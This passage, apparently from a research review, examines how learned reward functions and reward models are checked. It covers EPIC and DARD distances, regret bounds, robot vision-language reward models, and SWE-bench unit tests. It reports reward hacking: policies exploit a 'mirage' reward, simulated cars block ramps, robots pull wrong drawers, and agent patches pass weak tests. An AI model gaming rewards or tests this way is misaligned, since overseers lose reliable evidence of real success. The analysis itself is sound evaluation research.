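An agent that acts at random rarely gets around the wall. The expert gets around it but then heads straight for the goal. The mixture often gets around the wall during an expert stretch, then wanders off course during a random one, which can take it to the mirage.

This mixture worked because the mirage was near the expert's route, the area that random stretches of about 20 steps mostly explore. If the mirage had been at the end of a long side passage, the mixture might have missed it, because the agent would have needed skill to get there and the expert stretches would have kept sending the agent back towards the goal.

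Gleave and colleagues also tried four deliberately bad distributions:

- **Shuffled** combines states, actions and next states from random behaviour as if they were unrelated.
- **Ind** draws the components of each state and next state independently from a bell curve, which produces physically impossible jumps.
- **Jail** confines a random policy to a square 0.09 units wide, with the goal 0.5 units away.
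- **Wrong corner** uses a policy that goes to the corner opposite the goal.

The distances, again multiplied by 1,000, were:

| Reward | Shuffled | Ind | Jail | Wrong corner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned from reward values | 128 | 398 | 705 | 206 |
| Learned from preferences | 147 | 433 | 463 | 349 |
| AIRL, states only | 573 | 541 | 713 | 710 |
| AIRL, states and actions | 771 | 628 | 558 | 669 |
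| Mirage | 42.4 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.05 |

Mirage has the smallest distance in every column, and in three of them it looks perfect. Jail also makes a good reward look bad: the one learned from reward values scores 705, about the same as an AIRL reward that trains poor policies. The true reward probably varies so little inside such a small square that the correlation mostly reflects noise in the learned reward. (The paper says that the order of the four learned rewards changes under only one of these distributions, but its results show two changes. The AIRL rewards swap places under the wrong-corner policy as well as under Jail.)

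### What training a policy reveals and what it misses

Training a policy on Mirage exposes the problem, because the return falls to −30.4. Random actions rarely reach the mirage, but training pushes the policy towards any high reward it finds. The rollout method can still miss errors that matter only in a different environment, as the earlier example with states A, B and C showed.

Gleave and colleagues give another example with two rewards, Path and Cliff, on a three-by-three grid. When every move succeeds, both rewards have the same best policy, which goes along the middle row, so watching trained policies would suggest that the rewards are equivalent. If the agent sometimes slips, the best policy under Cliff takes the top row instead, accepting a penalty of 1 to avoid the risk of a penalty of 4. Even without any slipping, the EPIC distance between the two rewards is 0.27, or 270 on the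 scale above.

The two AIRL rewards had a different problem. The policies trained alongside them earned −5.43 and −5.05, about as much as a policy trained on the true reward, but new policies trained from scratch on the finished rewards earned only −27.3 and −30.7. The rewards were apparently reasonable on the transitions the original policies made, but not on those a new policy makes while learning, so anyone who had watched only the original policies would have approved both.

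The researchers then moved the wall. Policies from the first maze ran into it, so the researchers trained new ones in the second maze. The distances measured in the first maze still predicted which rewards would work. Policies trained on the two rewards with small distances got returns of −6.30 and −5.04, while those trained on the AIRL rewards and Mirage got between −22.7 and −29.1. Training on the reward learned from preferences gave a higher return than training on the true reward (−6.59), although both returns were measured by the true reward. A training result therefore also depends on how easy a reward is to learn from.

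In a simpler task, a quick version of EPIC made 25 comparisons in 17 seconds, while training policies took over four hours. EPIC can also track how a learned reward changes during training. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (2023) reports EPIC distances from the true reward under two distributions, one uniform over possible transitions and one from an expert policy with some added randomness. The distances began to rise after 400,000 training steps, so longer training seems to have made the learned rewards worse.

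### The regret bound and K

Gleave and colleagues prove that a small EPIC distance limits regret. Suppose a policy is optimal for the candidate reward. Its regret, measured by the true reward R, is at most

16 × K × ‖R‖₂ × D / (1 − γ),

where D is the EPIC distance and ‖R‖₂ measures the overall size of the true reward. K connects the coverage distribution to the behaviour of trained policies. It must be large enough that, for every transition and at every time step,

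K × (probability under the coverage distribution) ≥ (probability under the optimal policy).

This must hold for the optimal policies of both rewards, so K is the largest factor by which either policy makes a transition more often than the test data does. If an optimal policy makes a transition half the time and the test data includes it once in 10,000 samples, K is at least 0.5/0.0001 = 5,000. If the test data never includes that transition, no finite K works, so there is no bound.

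A K of 5,000 makes the bound nearly useless. Suppose every reward is 1 or −1, so that ‖R‖₂ is 1, and γ is 0.99. Returns then lie between −100 and 100, so a bound on lost return is informative only if it is below 200. The bound is 1,600 × K × D. With K = 5,000, it falls below 200 only if D is under 0.000025. EPIC's estimate of the distance between the PointMaze reward and itself, which should be zero, was about twice that. If K were 1, the bound would be below 200 for any D under 0.125.

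The bound is consistent with the Mirage result. An optimal policy for Mirage presumably spends much time near the mirage, where random and expert policies almost never go. PointMaze has infinitely many states, so a different version of the theorem applies. This version replaces K with a measure of how far apart the two distributions are, and assumes that the rewards change smoothly.

Spreading the test data evenly over all combinations of state, action and next state only partly solves the problem, because it guarantees only that K is no more than the number of combinations. A ten-by-ten grid with four actions has 100 × 4 × 100 = 40,000 of them. Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025), in *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, point out that an agent that can only move to neighbouring squares can make fewer than 400 different transitions on such a grid. Spreading the data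 evenly over just those would bring the limit on K below 400. Gleave and colleagues therefore recommend covering plausible transitions broadly and leaving out impossible ones. However, K depends on the candidate's optimal policy, which nobody knows before training.

*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) argues that the bound also measures regret on the wrong scale. If every policy earns between 99 and 100 points, a loss of 1 point is the largest possible, but it is small compared with the overall size of the reward. The paper proposes a family of distances, also called STARC, that limit regret as a share of the gap between the best and worst possible returns. A small STARC distance guarantees low regret, and a large one means that some pair of policies would have high regret.

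In a test on 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments, the correlation with regret was 0.778 for EPIC and 0.856 for a comparable STARC distance. The proofs assume a finite environment and exact calculation, which is impractical in large environments. When the researchers estimated a STARC distance from samples in a simulated robot-arm task, the distance between the true reward and a shaped copy of it was about 0.90 instead of 0. The estimates still ranked the rewards in the expected order.

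### When a low average error guarantees low regret

Developers more often measure a learned reward's average error on a data set. In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2024) study which data distributions make a low average error enough to ensure low regret. They call a distribution safe, for a given error and regret limit, if every policy that is optimal for a reward function with at most that average error stays within the limit.

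Their positive result is that a distribution which gives every combination of state and action a positive probability is safe if the average error is small enough. The rarer the least likely combination, the smaller the error must be. For example, an average error of 0.001 could come entirely from an error of 10 on a combination that makes up one ten-thousandth of the data. Ruling that out requires a much lower average.

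The negative result is that, for any fixed error above zero, some distributions are unsafe. Suppose the states and actions a bad policy uses make up less than 1% of the data. An altered reward could give those state-action pairs the highest reward available anywhere and match the true reward everywhere else. The bad policy would then earn the maximum at every step, making it optimal under the altered reward. The average error would still be below 1% of the reward's range, because the two rewards agree on the rest of the data. Mirage works in much the same way.

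Choosing better data does not always help. Suppose there are 1,000 bad policies, no two of which ever take the same action in the same state. At least one of them must account for a thousandth of the data or less. A reward function can then favour that policy with an average error of only 0.2%, however the data is chosen. Fluri and colleagues show that similar problems can remain when training penalises a policy for moving away from a reference policy.

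These worst-case results prove that a harmful reward function could pass the test, but they don't measure how often a learning algorithm would produce one. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) provides some evidence that the problem also arises with rewards that weren't designed to cause it. The paper examines five tasks in which a plausible reward correlated with the true one under an ordinary base policy. In all five, optimising the plausible reward without restrictions led to a lower true reward than the base policy achieved.

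One task was to control a few self-driving cars among human drivers. Under normal driving, a high average speed was a good indicator that journeys were short. But the trained cars learned to block the motorway's entry ramps, which kept traffic on the motorway fast while everyone on the ramps waited. The true return, in thousands, fell from −2.28 to −57.38. These tasks don't show how common the problem is, because several were already known examples of it.

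Laidlaw and colleagues also prove a guarantee that takes into account how far the new policy moves from the base policy. Let r be the correlation between the two rewards under the base policy. Measured in standard deviations, the gain in true return is at least

(1/r) × (gain in the optimised reward − √((1 − r²)χ²)).

χ² is the ratio of how often the new policy visits each state-action pair to how often the base policy does, averaged over the new policy's behaviour, minus 1. K is a maximum instead of an average. In the earlier example, a policy that spends half its time on something with a base probability of 0.0001 has a χ² of about 0.5 × 5,000 = 2,500. With a correlation of 0.99, the square root is about 7, so the optimised reward would have to rise by more than seven standard deviations before the formula guaranteed any true improvement.

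A policy can end up in unfamiliar situations even if each of its choices looks familiar. In a simulation of insulin treatment, the optimised reward gave too much weight to the cost of insulin. A policy that gave only slightly less insulin than the base policy at each step could drive blood sugar far outside the healthy range. Penalising differences from the base policy in the situations reached raised the true return from the base policy's −72.6 thousand to −47.6 thousand, while penalising differences in individual actions gave no improvement.

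### Comparing rewards only on possible transitions

EPIC can also go wrong by testing rewards on too many transitions. To remove shaping, it averages over jumps from each state to randomly drawn states, and many of these jumps are impossible. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a home robot teleporting across a room. A learned reward was not trained on anything like this, so its score for the jump is arbitrary, but EPIC still includes that score in the average.

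Their alternative, the Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance (DARD), keeps the structure of EPIC's formula but uses a model of the environment to draw next states that an agent could reach from s or s′. One term still pairs states that may not directly follow each other, but they are usually close. Like EPIC, DARD then correlates the corrected rewards.

Wulfe and colleagues compared the two measures on a task with moving balls to avoid and on a robot-arm task. One of their rewards, Feasibility, matched a shaped version of the true reward on possible transitions and returned random noise on impossible ones. These are the results under random behaviour, with distances multiplied by 1,000 and higher returns better:

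| Task | Reward | EPIC | DARD | Return after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving balls | True reward | 0 | 0 | 9.61 |
| Moving balls | Feasibility | 642 | 0 | 12.2 |
| Moving balls | Learned from reward values | 690 | 28.4 | 12.0 |
| Moving balls | Learned from preferences | 697 | 110 | 10.8 |
| Robot arm | True reward | 0 | 0 | 82.4 |
| Robot arm | Learned from reward values | 182 | 49.7 | 82.3 |
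| Robot arm | Learned from preferences | 165 | 63.5 | 32.8 |

In the task with the balls, EPIC gives large distances to three rewards that train good policies. On the robot arm, it slightly favours the reward that trains the worse policy. DARD orders the learned rewards correctly on both tasks, but its distances don't show how much the policies differ on the robot arm. The two rewards have distances of 49.7 and 63.5, and their policies have returns of 82.3 and 32.8 respectively.

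DARD gains this accuracy by assuming that the environment will work the same way after training. If the environment changes, transitions that DARD mostly ignored as impossible may start to occur. EPIC includes them for this reason. Skalse and colleagues add that DARD has no proven regret bound, and that rewards for impossible transitions can still affect it through its one inexact term.

DARD also did poorly on PointMaze itself. For a reward learned from individual values, it gave a distance of 195 under random behaviour, compared with 14.8 for EPIC. Wulfe and colleagues explain that steps in PointMaze are so short that neighbouring transitions have almost the same reward, and subtracting the neighbours' average leaves mostly noise. When they made each step five times longer, DARD's distance fell to 16.3.

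DARD would probably not have exposed Mirage either. It removes shaping differently, but it still computes the final correlation on transitions from the coverage distribution. If no sampled transition comes near the mirage, the two rewards are indistinguishable under either measure.

Small data sets also cause problems, because both measures need averages over many transitions and a recorded data set may contain only a few of them, with no reward values for the rest. Nyanhongo and colleagues found that this distorts the correction for shaping. They propose a distance with additional averaging terms, which works better when samples are sparse. In their tests, rewards inferred from the same agent's behaviour scored as more similar under this distance, and rewards from different agents as less similar. The distance makes better use of the transitions in a data set, but it cannot supply reward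 values for places that no recorded agent visited.

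## Robot reward models checked on successful demonstrations

Expert behaviour did not reveal the error in the Mirage reward because the expert never came close to the situations where the reward was wrong. Robot learning has a similar gap on a larger scale, because most public robot data consists of demonstrations and laboratories usually discard failed runs. The recordings available for building and checking a reward model therefore mainly show successes.

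### How a vision-language model scores a video

A vision-language model is an AI system that takes images and text as input and produces text. To use one as a reward model, engineers give it frames from a video of a robot and an instruction such as "put the cup on the shelf", then ask how far the task has progressed. Some models give the whole run a single score, while others score every frame so that training can reward each step forward.

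A model that sees the frames in order can simply give later ones higher scores. *Vision Language Models are In-Context Value Learners* (2024) introduced GVL, a method that shuffles the frames so that the model has to judge each one by what it shows. GVL uses the first frame as a reference point, because many robot videos would look as plausible in reverse.

Other reward models learn from recordings. Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *Position*, describe one called ReWiND. It is trained to give artificially altered videos a score of 0, and to give a successful video of length T a score of t/T at time t. On the successful videos, a perfectly trained model's score would therefore show only how much of the video has passed.

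The usual check of frame-by-frame scores is value-order correlation. Researchers score the frames of a successful demonstration and correlate the scores with the frames' order in time. The result is 1 if later frames always score higher. The idea is that a robot that eventually succeeds should get closer to its goal over time.

A clock passes this check perfectly. Suppose a robot carries a cup to a shelf in one run and drops it in another:

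| Frame | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True progress, successful run | 0% | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% |
| True progress, run with a drop | 0% | 20% | 40% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Score from a clock | 0% | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% |

The clock scores every frame of the successful run correctly. It also gives 100% to the last frame of the other run, where the cup is on the floor, but value-order correlation misses this error because researchers calculate it only on successful runs. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) included a clock in its tests. The clock's value-order correlation was 1.000, and the best real model's was 0.929.

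### Failures made from successful runs

Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026), in *RoboReward*, tried to fill the gap by creating failure examples from successful demonstrations. Their reward model grades a whole run from 1 (nothing relevant changed) to 5 (the final state meets every requirement). Most of their videos came from Open X-Embodiment, a collection of about a million robot demonstrations, and all the videos from that collection earned a 5. To get lower-graded examples, they altered the demonstrations in two ways.

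Sometimes they kept the video and changed the instruction. A video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot deserves a 5 for that task, partial credit if the instruction is to put the pepper on a shelf, and a 1 if the instruction is to clean the pot. Other times they kept the instruction and cut the video short. AI models wrote the new instructions and filtered out examples with doubtful grades, and a person checked every example in the test set.

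Lee and colleagues also added real runs from RoboArena, a project in which people set tasks for robot policies and grade the results. RoboArena supplied 7,337 of the 45,072 training examples and 1,000 of the 2,831 test examples, including unstaged failures.

Each source covers different failures. The table includes reversed video, which ReWiND uses:

| Source of failures | What it can show | What it leaves out |
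|---|---|---|
| Changed instruction | A skilled run that does the wrong task | Drops, spills, collisions and other clumsy execution |
| Video cut short | A task left unfinished | Progress that the robot makes and then loses |
| Video played backwards | A task moving away from completion | A real drop, in which the object falls while time runs forwards |
| Real policy rollouts | Mistakes that those policies make | Mistakes that only other policies or robots make |

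Altered demonstrations can also be mislabelled. Chen (2026), in *RoboJev*, trained a success detector partly on shortened videos and notes that a shortened video may still show the robot fulfilling a short instruction. For instance, a robot told to pick up a cup may have done so before the cut.

To see what the altered demonstrations contributed, Lee and colleagues trained the smaller of their two models, RoboReward-4B, with and without them. These are the average errors on the five-point scale:

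| Training data | Error on the whole test set | Error on real RoboArena runs |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 0.845 | 0.806 |
| Without shortened videos | 1.075 | 0.813 |
| Without any altered demonstrations | 1.450 | 0.797 |

The altered demonstrations greatly reduced the overall error but made almost no difference on real runs. Lee and colleagues conclude that a general reward model needs the variety these demonstrations provide, since RoboArena uses only one type of robot. However, the overall figure averages 23 groups of test examples, and all but RoboArena consist of demonstrations and failures made by the same two methods. Much of the improvement may therefore come from learning to recognise the failures those methods produce.

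A test set also needs more than one wording of each instruction, because a single wording can't reveal whether a model's grade changes with the phrasing. Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (RoboRMBench)*, kept each video fixed and rephrased its instruction without changing the meaning. In one example, a model's grade for the same video went from 1 to 5 when "Pick radish, then place in pink bowl" became "After picking radish, place in pink bowl". When the rephrasing switched between describing an action and describing its result, the general model Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite gave both a failing and a passing grade to 61% of the videos. RoboReward-4B did so for 9%.

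### Evidence that accuracy on held-out runs matters

Lee and colleagues found evidence that ordinary accuracy tests are useful. They took versions of a reward model from different stages of its training, measured each version's errors on held-out runs of three simulated tasks, and used each version to train policies. The reward model's accuracy had a correlation of 0.83 with the policy's success.

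This relationship is strong, but the versions ranged from untrained to fully trained, and telling a poor reward model from a good one is easier than choosing between two good ones. The held-out runs also came from the same simulated tasks as the policy training, so the test set was unusually well matched to its use.

They then trained a real robot arm on two tasks that the reward models had not seen. The percentages below are success rates over 20 trials:

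| Source of reward | Moving a toy monkey onto a towel | Opening a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward-8B | 50% | 80% |
| Human | 75% | 90% |

RoboReward-8B had also made smaller errors than Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 on the test set (0.665 against 0.906), so the test ranked the two models correctly. RoboReward-8B and human rewards had only 20 trials each, so the remaining gap between them could be due to chance.

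The weaker model, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, gave a 5 to a run in which the gripper missed the drawer handle and the drawer stayed shut, but a 2 to a run in which the drawer opened. When Lee and colleagues prompted it to describe the failed run, it generated a description in which the fingers closed around the handle and the arm dragged the box. It had apparently inferred the usual sequence of events from partial evidence.

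### Real runs ranked by people

Tian and colleagues checked three reward models against human rankings of real RoboArena runs. The models were ReWiND, GVL using GPT-5, and Dopamine, a vision-language model trained to estimate progress. For each task, they added up a model's scores over each run and counted how many pairs of runs it put in the same order as the human evaluator.

On simple tasks such as picking up an object and putting it down, the models ordered 72% to 77% of pairs correctly. On tasks with tools, such as wiping a whiteboard, they ordered only 52% to 62% correctly, where guessing would give 50%. If there are no ties, these figures correspond to Trajectory Alignment Coefficients of 0.44 to 0.54 for simple tasks and 0.04 to 0.24 for tool use. Some errors may come from adding up the scores, because a run can get a higher total just by lasting longer.

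In one failed run, which Tian and colleagues recorded themselves, a robot had to lift a lid with two hands and put it on the table without hitting a bowl. The lid hit the bowl, but the scores of all three models kept rising. In another, a robot spilled some nuts outside the plate while pouring them from a cup, and the scores from GVL and ReWiND kept rising. Both robots carried out the steps of the task in the right order, so a test of time order would not expose either error.

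The researchers also tried giving GVL examples of failure before it scored a run. Written descriptions hardly helped. Adding videos of real failures raised accuracy by about 8% on simple tasks, and adding frame-by-frame scores for those failures raised it by about 10% even on pouring and tool use. The examples came from the same tasks as the test runs, so the results do not show how much such examples would help on a new task.

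Tian and colleagues argue that a lack of senses such as touch and hearing is not the main problem with reward models, because people can recognise these failures without them. They also argue that a model cannot replace learning from failures with reporting its own uncertainty, because a false positive rate is very hard to estimate from successes alone.

### Separating progress from its usual signs

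In a successful demonstration, time passes, the robot moves as expected, objects reach their places, and the camera usually shows the result. A reward model could rely on any of these and still get good scores, because they occur together. Liang and colleagues built a test set, RRM-Bench-1K, to separate them.

The dataset contains 1,117 videos of robots running learned policies on 52 real tasks. The researchers deliberately selected runs that included failures, but the failures themselves arose naturally. Annotators marked when the robot completed, failed or undid each part of a task, and a program turned their marks into a progress label for every moment. The label falls when the robot undoes something it has achieved.

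Four groups of videos, or suites, each target a different shortcut:

| Suite | Example | What a correct score would do |
|---|---|---|
| Motion without effect | A robot wipes with an empty gripper | Stay below the score of a run that removes the stain |
| Wrong object or destination | A robot puts a product in the wrong basket | Stay below the score of a run that follows the instruction |
| Achievement later lost | A robot shelves a book and then knocks it down | Fall when the book falls |
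| Hidden view | A wrist camera does not show the inside of a drawer | Show that the evidence is insufficient |

Except for hidden views, such cases are rare in ordinary runs, so a random sample would contain few of them. Collecting them let Liang and colleagues compare how reward models handle each one, but the results do not estimate how often the models would fail in normal use.

### Detecting lost progress

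The researchers tested 27 evaluators, including both specialised reward models and general AI models with suitable prompts. One test measured whether scores moved in the same direction as true progress. It compared the labels at one-second intervals and kept the 17,381 cases in which true progress changed. Progress rose in 15,679 of them and fell in 1,702. The test counted an unchanged score as a miss.

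The table shows results for some of the evaluators. Recall is the share of real falls that an evaluator detected, and precision is the share of its predicted falls that were real. F1 combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), so it is high only when both are high.

| Evaluator | Value-order correlation | Recall of falls | Precision | Falling F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clock | 1.000 | 0 | – | 0 |
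| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.929 | 0.237 | 0.697 | 0.354 |
| Flora-Rewarder | 0.915 | 0.472 | 0.172 | 0.252 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.898 | 0.244 | 0.736 | 0.366 |
| Robometer-4B | 0.832 | 0.263 | 0.181 | 0.214 |
| PRIMO-R1 | 0.828 | 0.181 | 0.135 | 0.154 |
| RoboReward-4B | 0.807 | 0.044 | 0.209 | 0.072 |
| GVL with Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.788 | 0.422 | 0.167 | 0.240 |
| VLAC-Cut | 0.695 | 0.268 | 0.276 | 0.272 |
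| Robo-Dopamine-GRM-3B | 0.324 | 0.401 | 0.135 | 0.202 |

RoboReward-4B detected about one fall in 23, although its value-order correlation was among the highest for specialised models. Its five grades are too coarse to register most changes, and its output stayed the same in about three quarters of cases. This is partly because Lee and colleagues designed the model to grade complete runs, whereas Liang and colleagues applied it to successively longer parts of each video.

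Value-order correlation has some use. It ranked seven general models in much the same order as falling F1 did, with a rank correlation of 0.71. Among 18 specialised models, the rank correlation was only 0.38, and in about a third of pairs the model with the higher value-order correlation had the lower falling F1.

Overall accuracy would be misleading too. A program that always predicts rising progress is right 90.2% of the time. Its F1 is about 0.95 for rises and 0 for falls, which gives an average of 0.474. Half of the 18 specialised models scored below 0.474. High recall can also mislead if false alarms are common. TOPReward caught half the falls, but also predicted a fall in 44% of cases where progress was rising.

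The labels also affect these results. About half of the falls (863) come at the end of a failed attempt, when the label drops after rising during the attempt. An evaluator whose score never rose would have no increase to reverse, but the test would still count a miss. Another 704 falls follow a dropped object or a failed release, where the setback is clearer.

### What each suite exposed

In one video of motion without effect, a robot tilts a watering can without watering the plant. Claude Opus 5.5 and five of the eight other evaluators in that comparison did not lower their scores after the failed attempt.

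Wrong destinations were especially hard for general models. Only 54 falls followed a placement in the wrong place. When the models scored whole sequences of frames, they detected at most 6% of these falls, compared with 12% to 39% of falls after a drop or failed release. A dropped object looks like a setback in any task, but recognising that a product is in the wrong basket requires checking the instruction.

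Losses of something already achieved were often easier to detect. Robometer detected 55% and one version of Robo-Dopamine detected 68%, but RoboReward detected none. VLAC-Cut, which had the best falling F1 of the specialised single-camera models, detected only 15%. These figures come from 66 falls in seven runs, so they could easily change with more data.

Hiding the important part of the scene lowered performance for 24 of 26 evaluators. In one successful run, a robot put a bottle opener in a drawer. Claude Opus 5.5 gave a final score of 1.00 from the front camera and 0.04 from the wrist camera, which could not see inside the drawer. A user could not tell from either score that the wrist view was inadequate.

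Liang and colleagues also tried 22 videos that showed no evidence of the task. When they gave general models two frames and asked whether progress had risen or fallen, six of the seven answered "risen" in 55% to 99% of cases. The prompt required one of those two answers, which partly explains the results. When the same models scored whole sequences, their scores hardly changed.

### The knocked-over bookshelf

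One run combines several of these problems. A robot putting books back on a shelf made some progress but also had three failed attempts. The label rose briefly with each attempt, then fell back. After 19.6 seconds, the robot swept a shelved book and the shelf off the table, and the label dropped to 0.

For the same run, Liang and colleagues also kept a record that gives permanent credit for completed actions, and it ended at 0.25. A score based on elapsed time alone would have ended at 1. Of the three numbers, only the label of 0 reflects the final state of the task.

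Scores from five of the nine plotted evaluators dropped to 0.05 or below when the shelf fell. PRIMO-R1 and VLAC-Cut ended with higher scores than before the accident, and Flora-Rewarder stayed near 0.5. All three have a much higher value-order correlation than Robo-Dopamine-GRM-3B, whose score did fall. The researchers picked this run because it contained many reversals, so it illustrates the problem but can't be used to rank the models in general.

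### Choosing among finished runs

A reward model that misses a falling shelf may still be good enough to pick the most complete of several runs. In 28 tasks, Liang and colleagues checked whether the run with the highest final score was the most complete one. It was 85% of the time with scores from GPT-6.1 Sol and 75% with scores from Flora-Rewarder, compared with 44% for a random choice.

They also kept the tenth of all runs that each model scored highest, as an engineer might when selecting data to train a policy. All of Robometer's selected runs were fully complete, as were 93% of RoboReward's, compared with 47% for a random selection. RoboReward can therefore filter finished runs well even though it detects almost no falls along the way.

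The right test set depends on how the reward model will be used. Filtering recordings requires finished runs of varying quality, with human judgments of how each one ended. Stopping a robot when something goes wrong requires videos in which progress is lost, with the time of each loss. Training is the most demanding use, because the policy may find cases in which signs of progress don't match real progress.

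### Training that makes success and failure more common

Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CriticHack*, tested what happens in training. In simulation, a robot had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet whose upper drawer was already partly open. Before training, it succeeded in 17.2% of runs. In another 14.1% it failed and pulled the upper drawer further open instead. The researchers then trained the policy on several rewards, none of which changed during training:

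| Reward | Change in success, in percentage points | Change in wrong-drawer failures |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward-8B | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| The simulator's own measure of completion | +13.9 | +1.6 |

With Robometer, wrong-drawer failures rose by as much as successes did. The success rate alone would not show this, because by that measure all three rewards appeared to work. Robometer had the same effect on a physical robot, where wrong-drawer failures made up 8.3% of 120 trials before training, 24.2% after training on Robometer, and 10.0% after training on the simulator's measure.

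RoboReward's training data included many videos with changed instructions, which should teach a model to check what the robot was told to do. Even so, RoboReward-8B gave the same average score, 0.95, to successes and to failures where the robot used the wrong drawer.

#### Why overall accuracy hid the problem

Robometer had passed an ordinary accuracy check. Among the untrained policy's runs, it scores a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure 85% of the time. When the failure is a wrong-drawer run, that drops to 53.9%, slightly above the 50% expected by chance.

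The overall figure is a weighted average. Let λ be the share of failures that involve the wrong drawer. Then

overall accuracy = λ × (accuracy against wrong-drawer failures) + (1 − λ) × (accuracy against other failures).

Here λ is 14.1/82.8, or about 0.17, so accuracy against other failures must be about 0.91. Even if every wrong-drawer failure scored higher than every success, overall accuracy would still be 0.83 × 0.91, or about 0.76. The test set included the damaging failures, but most of the failures in the average came from robots that had barely touched a drawer.

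#### Predicting which failures will grow

Luo and colleagues explain the result with a standard model of training that penalises a policy for moving away from its starting point. In this model, the best policy multiplies the original probability of each trajectory by a factor proportional to

exp(reward / β),

where β is the strength of the penalty. When the penalty is strong, an outcome becomes more common if its average reward is higher than the average over all runs.

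Before training, Robometer's average score was 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong-drawer failures and 0.32 for all runs, which implies an average of about 0.18 for the remaining failures. Training therefore replaces those low-scoring failures with both successes and wrong-drawer failures. This can happen even if the reward model does not prefer the wrong drawer to the right one.

The comparison changes when one outcome mainly replaces another. In a second task, the robot had to stack a red cube on a block while a similar cube stood nearby. The untrained policy chose a cube by its position, so when it didn't stack the red cube, it usually stacked the other one. It therefore mattered whether Robometer scored the correct stack or the wrong one higher.

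Robometer tended to prefer stacks made with the cube in one particular position. The researchers predicted that training would therefore produce more wrong stacks when the wrong cube was in that position, and wrong stacks rose from 20% to 69%. When the two cubes swapped places, training reduced wrong stacks from 18% to 0% and raised success to 88%, so an engineer who tested only this arrangement would have judged the reward model excellent.

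#### A check before training

This reasoning leads to a check that needs only the untrained policy. Engineers run the policy, label each outcome, and compare the average reward for wrong-object runs with the average for the runs that wrong-object runs could replace. Luo and colleagues applied the check in nine training studies, and its prediction was right in all of them. They made seven of the predictions before training. The check took 120 to 512 runs, compared with 5,040 for a single round of training.

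They also found a fix that works in simulation. After each run, they returned every object not named in the instruction to its original position, rendered the images again, and used Robometer to score the new images. Opening the wrong drawer then earned no reward. Training on the new scores raised success by 14.1 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.9.

The check works only if someone thinks to treat wrong-object failures as a separate category. The untrained policy must also make the mistake often enough to give a meaningful average. Luo and colleagues note that training can create new behaviour. If a robot learned to pull the whole cabinet forward so that the drawer only appeared to open, its earlier runs would contain no examples of this behaviour to compare.

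## Unit tests as rewards, checked on reference solutions and on AI-written code

Researchers often check robot reward models only on successful demonstrations. In programming, the check can be even narrower, using only one successful solution per task.

The reward comes from unit tests, which are short programs that run a piece of code and compare the result with the expected one. Developers of AI coding agents, which read and edit software on their own, use these tests to train and evaluate the agents. SWE-bench, a widely used benchmark, takes its tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. Each task is based on a reported problem, called an issue, and a code change that fixed it. The project's maintainers merged that change, meaning they accepted it into the software. The agent gets the issue and the code from before the fix, and must write its own change, called a patch.

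OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains the grading. One set of tests fails on the old code and should pass once a patch fixes the issue. A second set passes on the old code and should still pass afterwards, to show that the patch hasn't broken anything else. The agent sees neither set. For a patch p, the reward is

R(p) = 1 if p passes every test in both sets, and 0 otherwise.

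The human judgment to compare the tests against is whether a maintainer would merge the patch. The tests score a patch too high if it passes but a maintainer would reject it, and too low if it fails but a maintainer would accept it.

### What the reference solution cannot show

The reference solution is the human change that originally fixed the issue. It passes the tests because they came with it, and the maintainers approved it by merging it, so the reward and the human judgment agree on it however bad the tests are. A test that accepts every patch would accept the reference solution, and so would a test that accepts only an exact copy of it. Running the tests on the old code as well rules out a test that accepts every patch, but not one that accepts only an exact copy.

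*UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu et al., 2025) gives an example from seaborn, a library for drawing charts. The task was to make a curve-fitting function handle missing data. The benchmark's test used data with missing values in both x and y. One agent's patch removed the missing values from x and y separately and raised an error if the resulting lists had different lengths. It passed the test but fails when only x has a missing value. The reference solution handles both cases, so running the test on it cannot show that the test was too weak.

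Which errors a check can find depends on which patches it uses:

| Patches checked | Over-rating | Under-rating |
|---|---|---|
| The reference solution | Cannot appear | Cannot appear |
| AI patches that pass the tests | Can appear | Cannot appear |
| AI patches that fail the tests | Cannot appear | Can appear |

Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SWEPatchTest*, measured how often tests that work on the reference solution also classify other patches correctly. They had AI agents write tests for 619 tasks, then ran those tests on the old code, the reference solution and an average of 133 other patches per task. The tests written by GPT-5.6 Sol passed the usual check, failing on the old code and passing on the reference solution, in 59.29% of tasks. They also classified every other patch correctly in only 9.21% of tasks, so about 84% of the test suites that passed the usual check got at least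 one patch wrong.

One mistake in 133 is enough to fail this standard, but the averages also show large errors. GPT-5.6 Sol's tests rejected 89% of the incorrect patches and accepted only 50% of the correct ones. A patch counted as correct if it passed the benchmark's official tests, so the study compares AI-written tests with official tests, not with human judgment. In a task from the web server Caddy, the AI-written tests didn't check the order of some addresses, as the official tests do. They also required an error for an empty setting, which the official tests do not. The issue specifies neither behaviour, so it doesn't settle which tests are right.

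### Maintainers review patches that passed

METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, asked four maintainers of three SWE-bench projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) to review AI-written patches as they would review real contributions. They reviewed 296 patches for 95 tasks, written by five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025. The 296 patches appear to include 31 that had failed the tests, which METR used for a separate check. The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human changes. METR did not tell them which patches came from AI.

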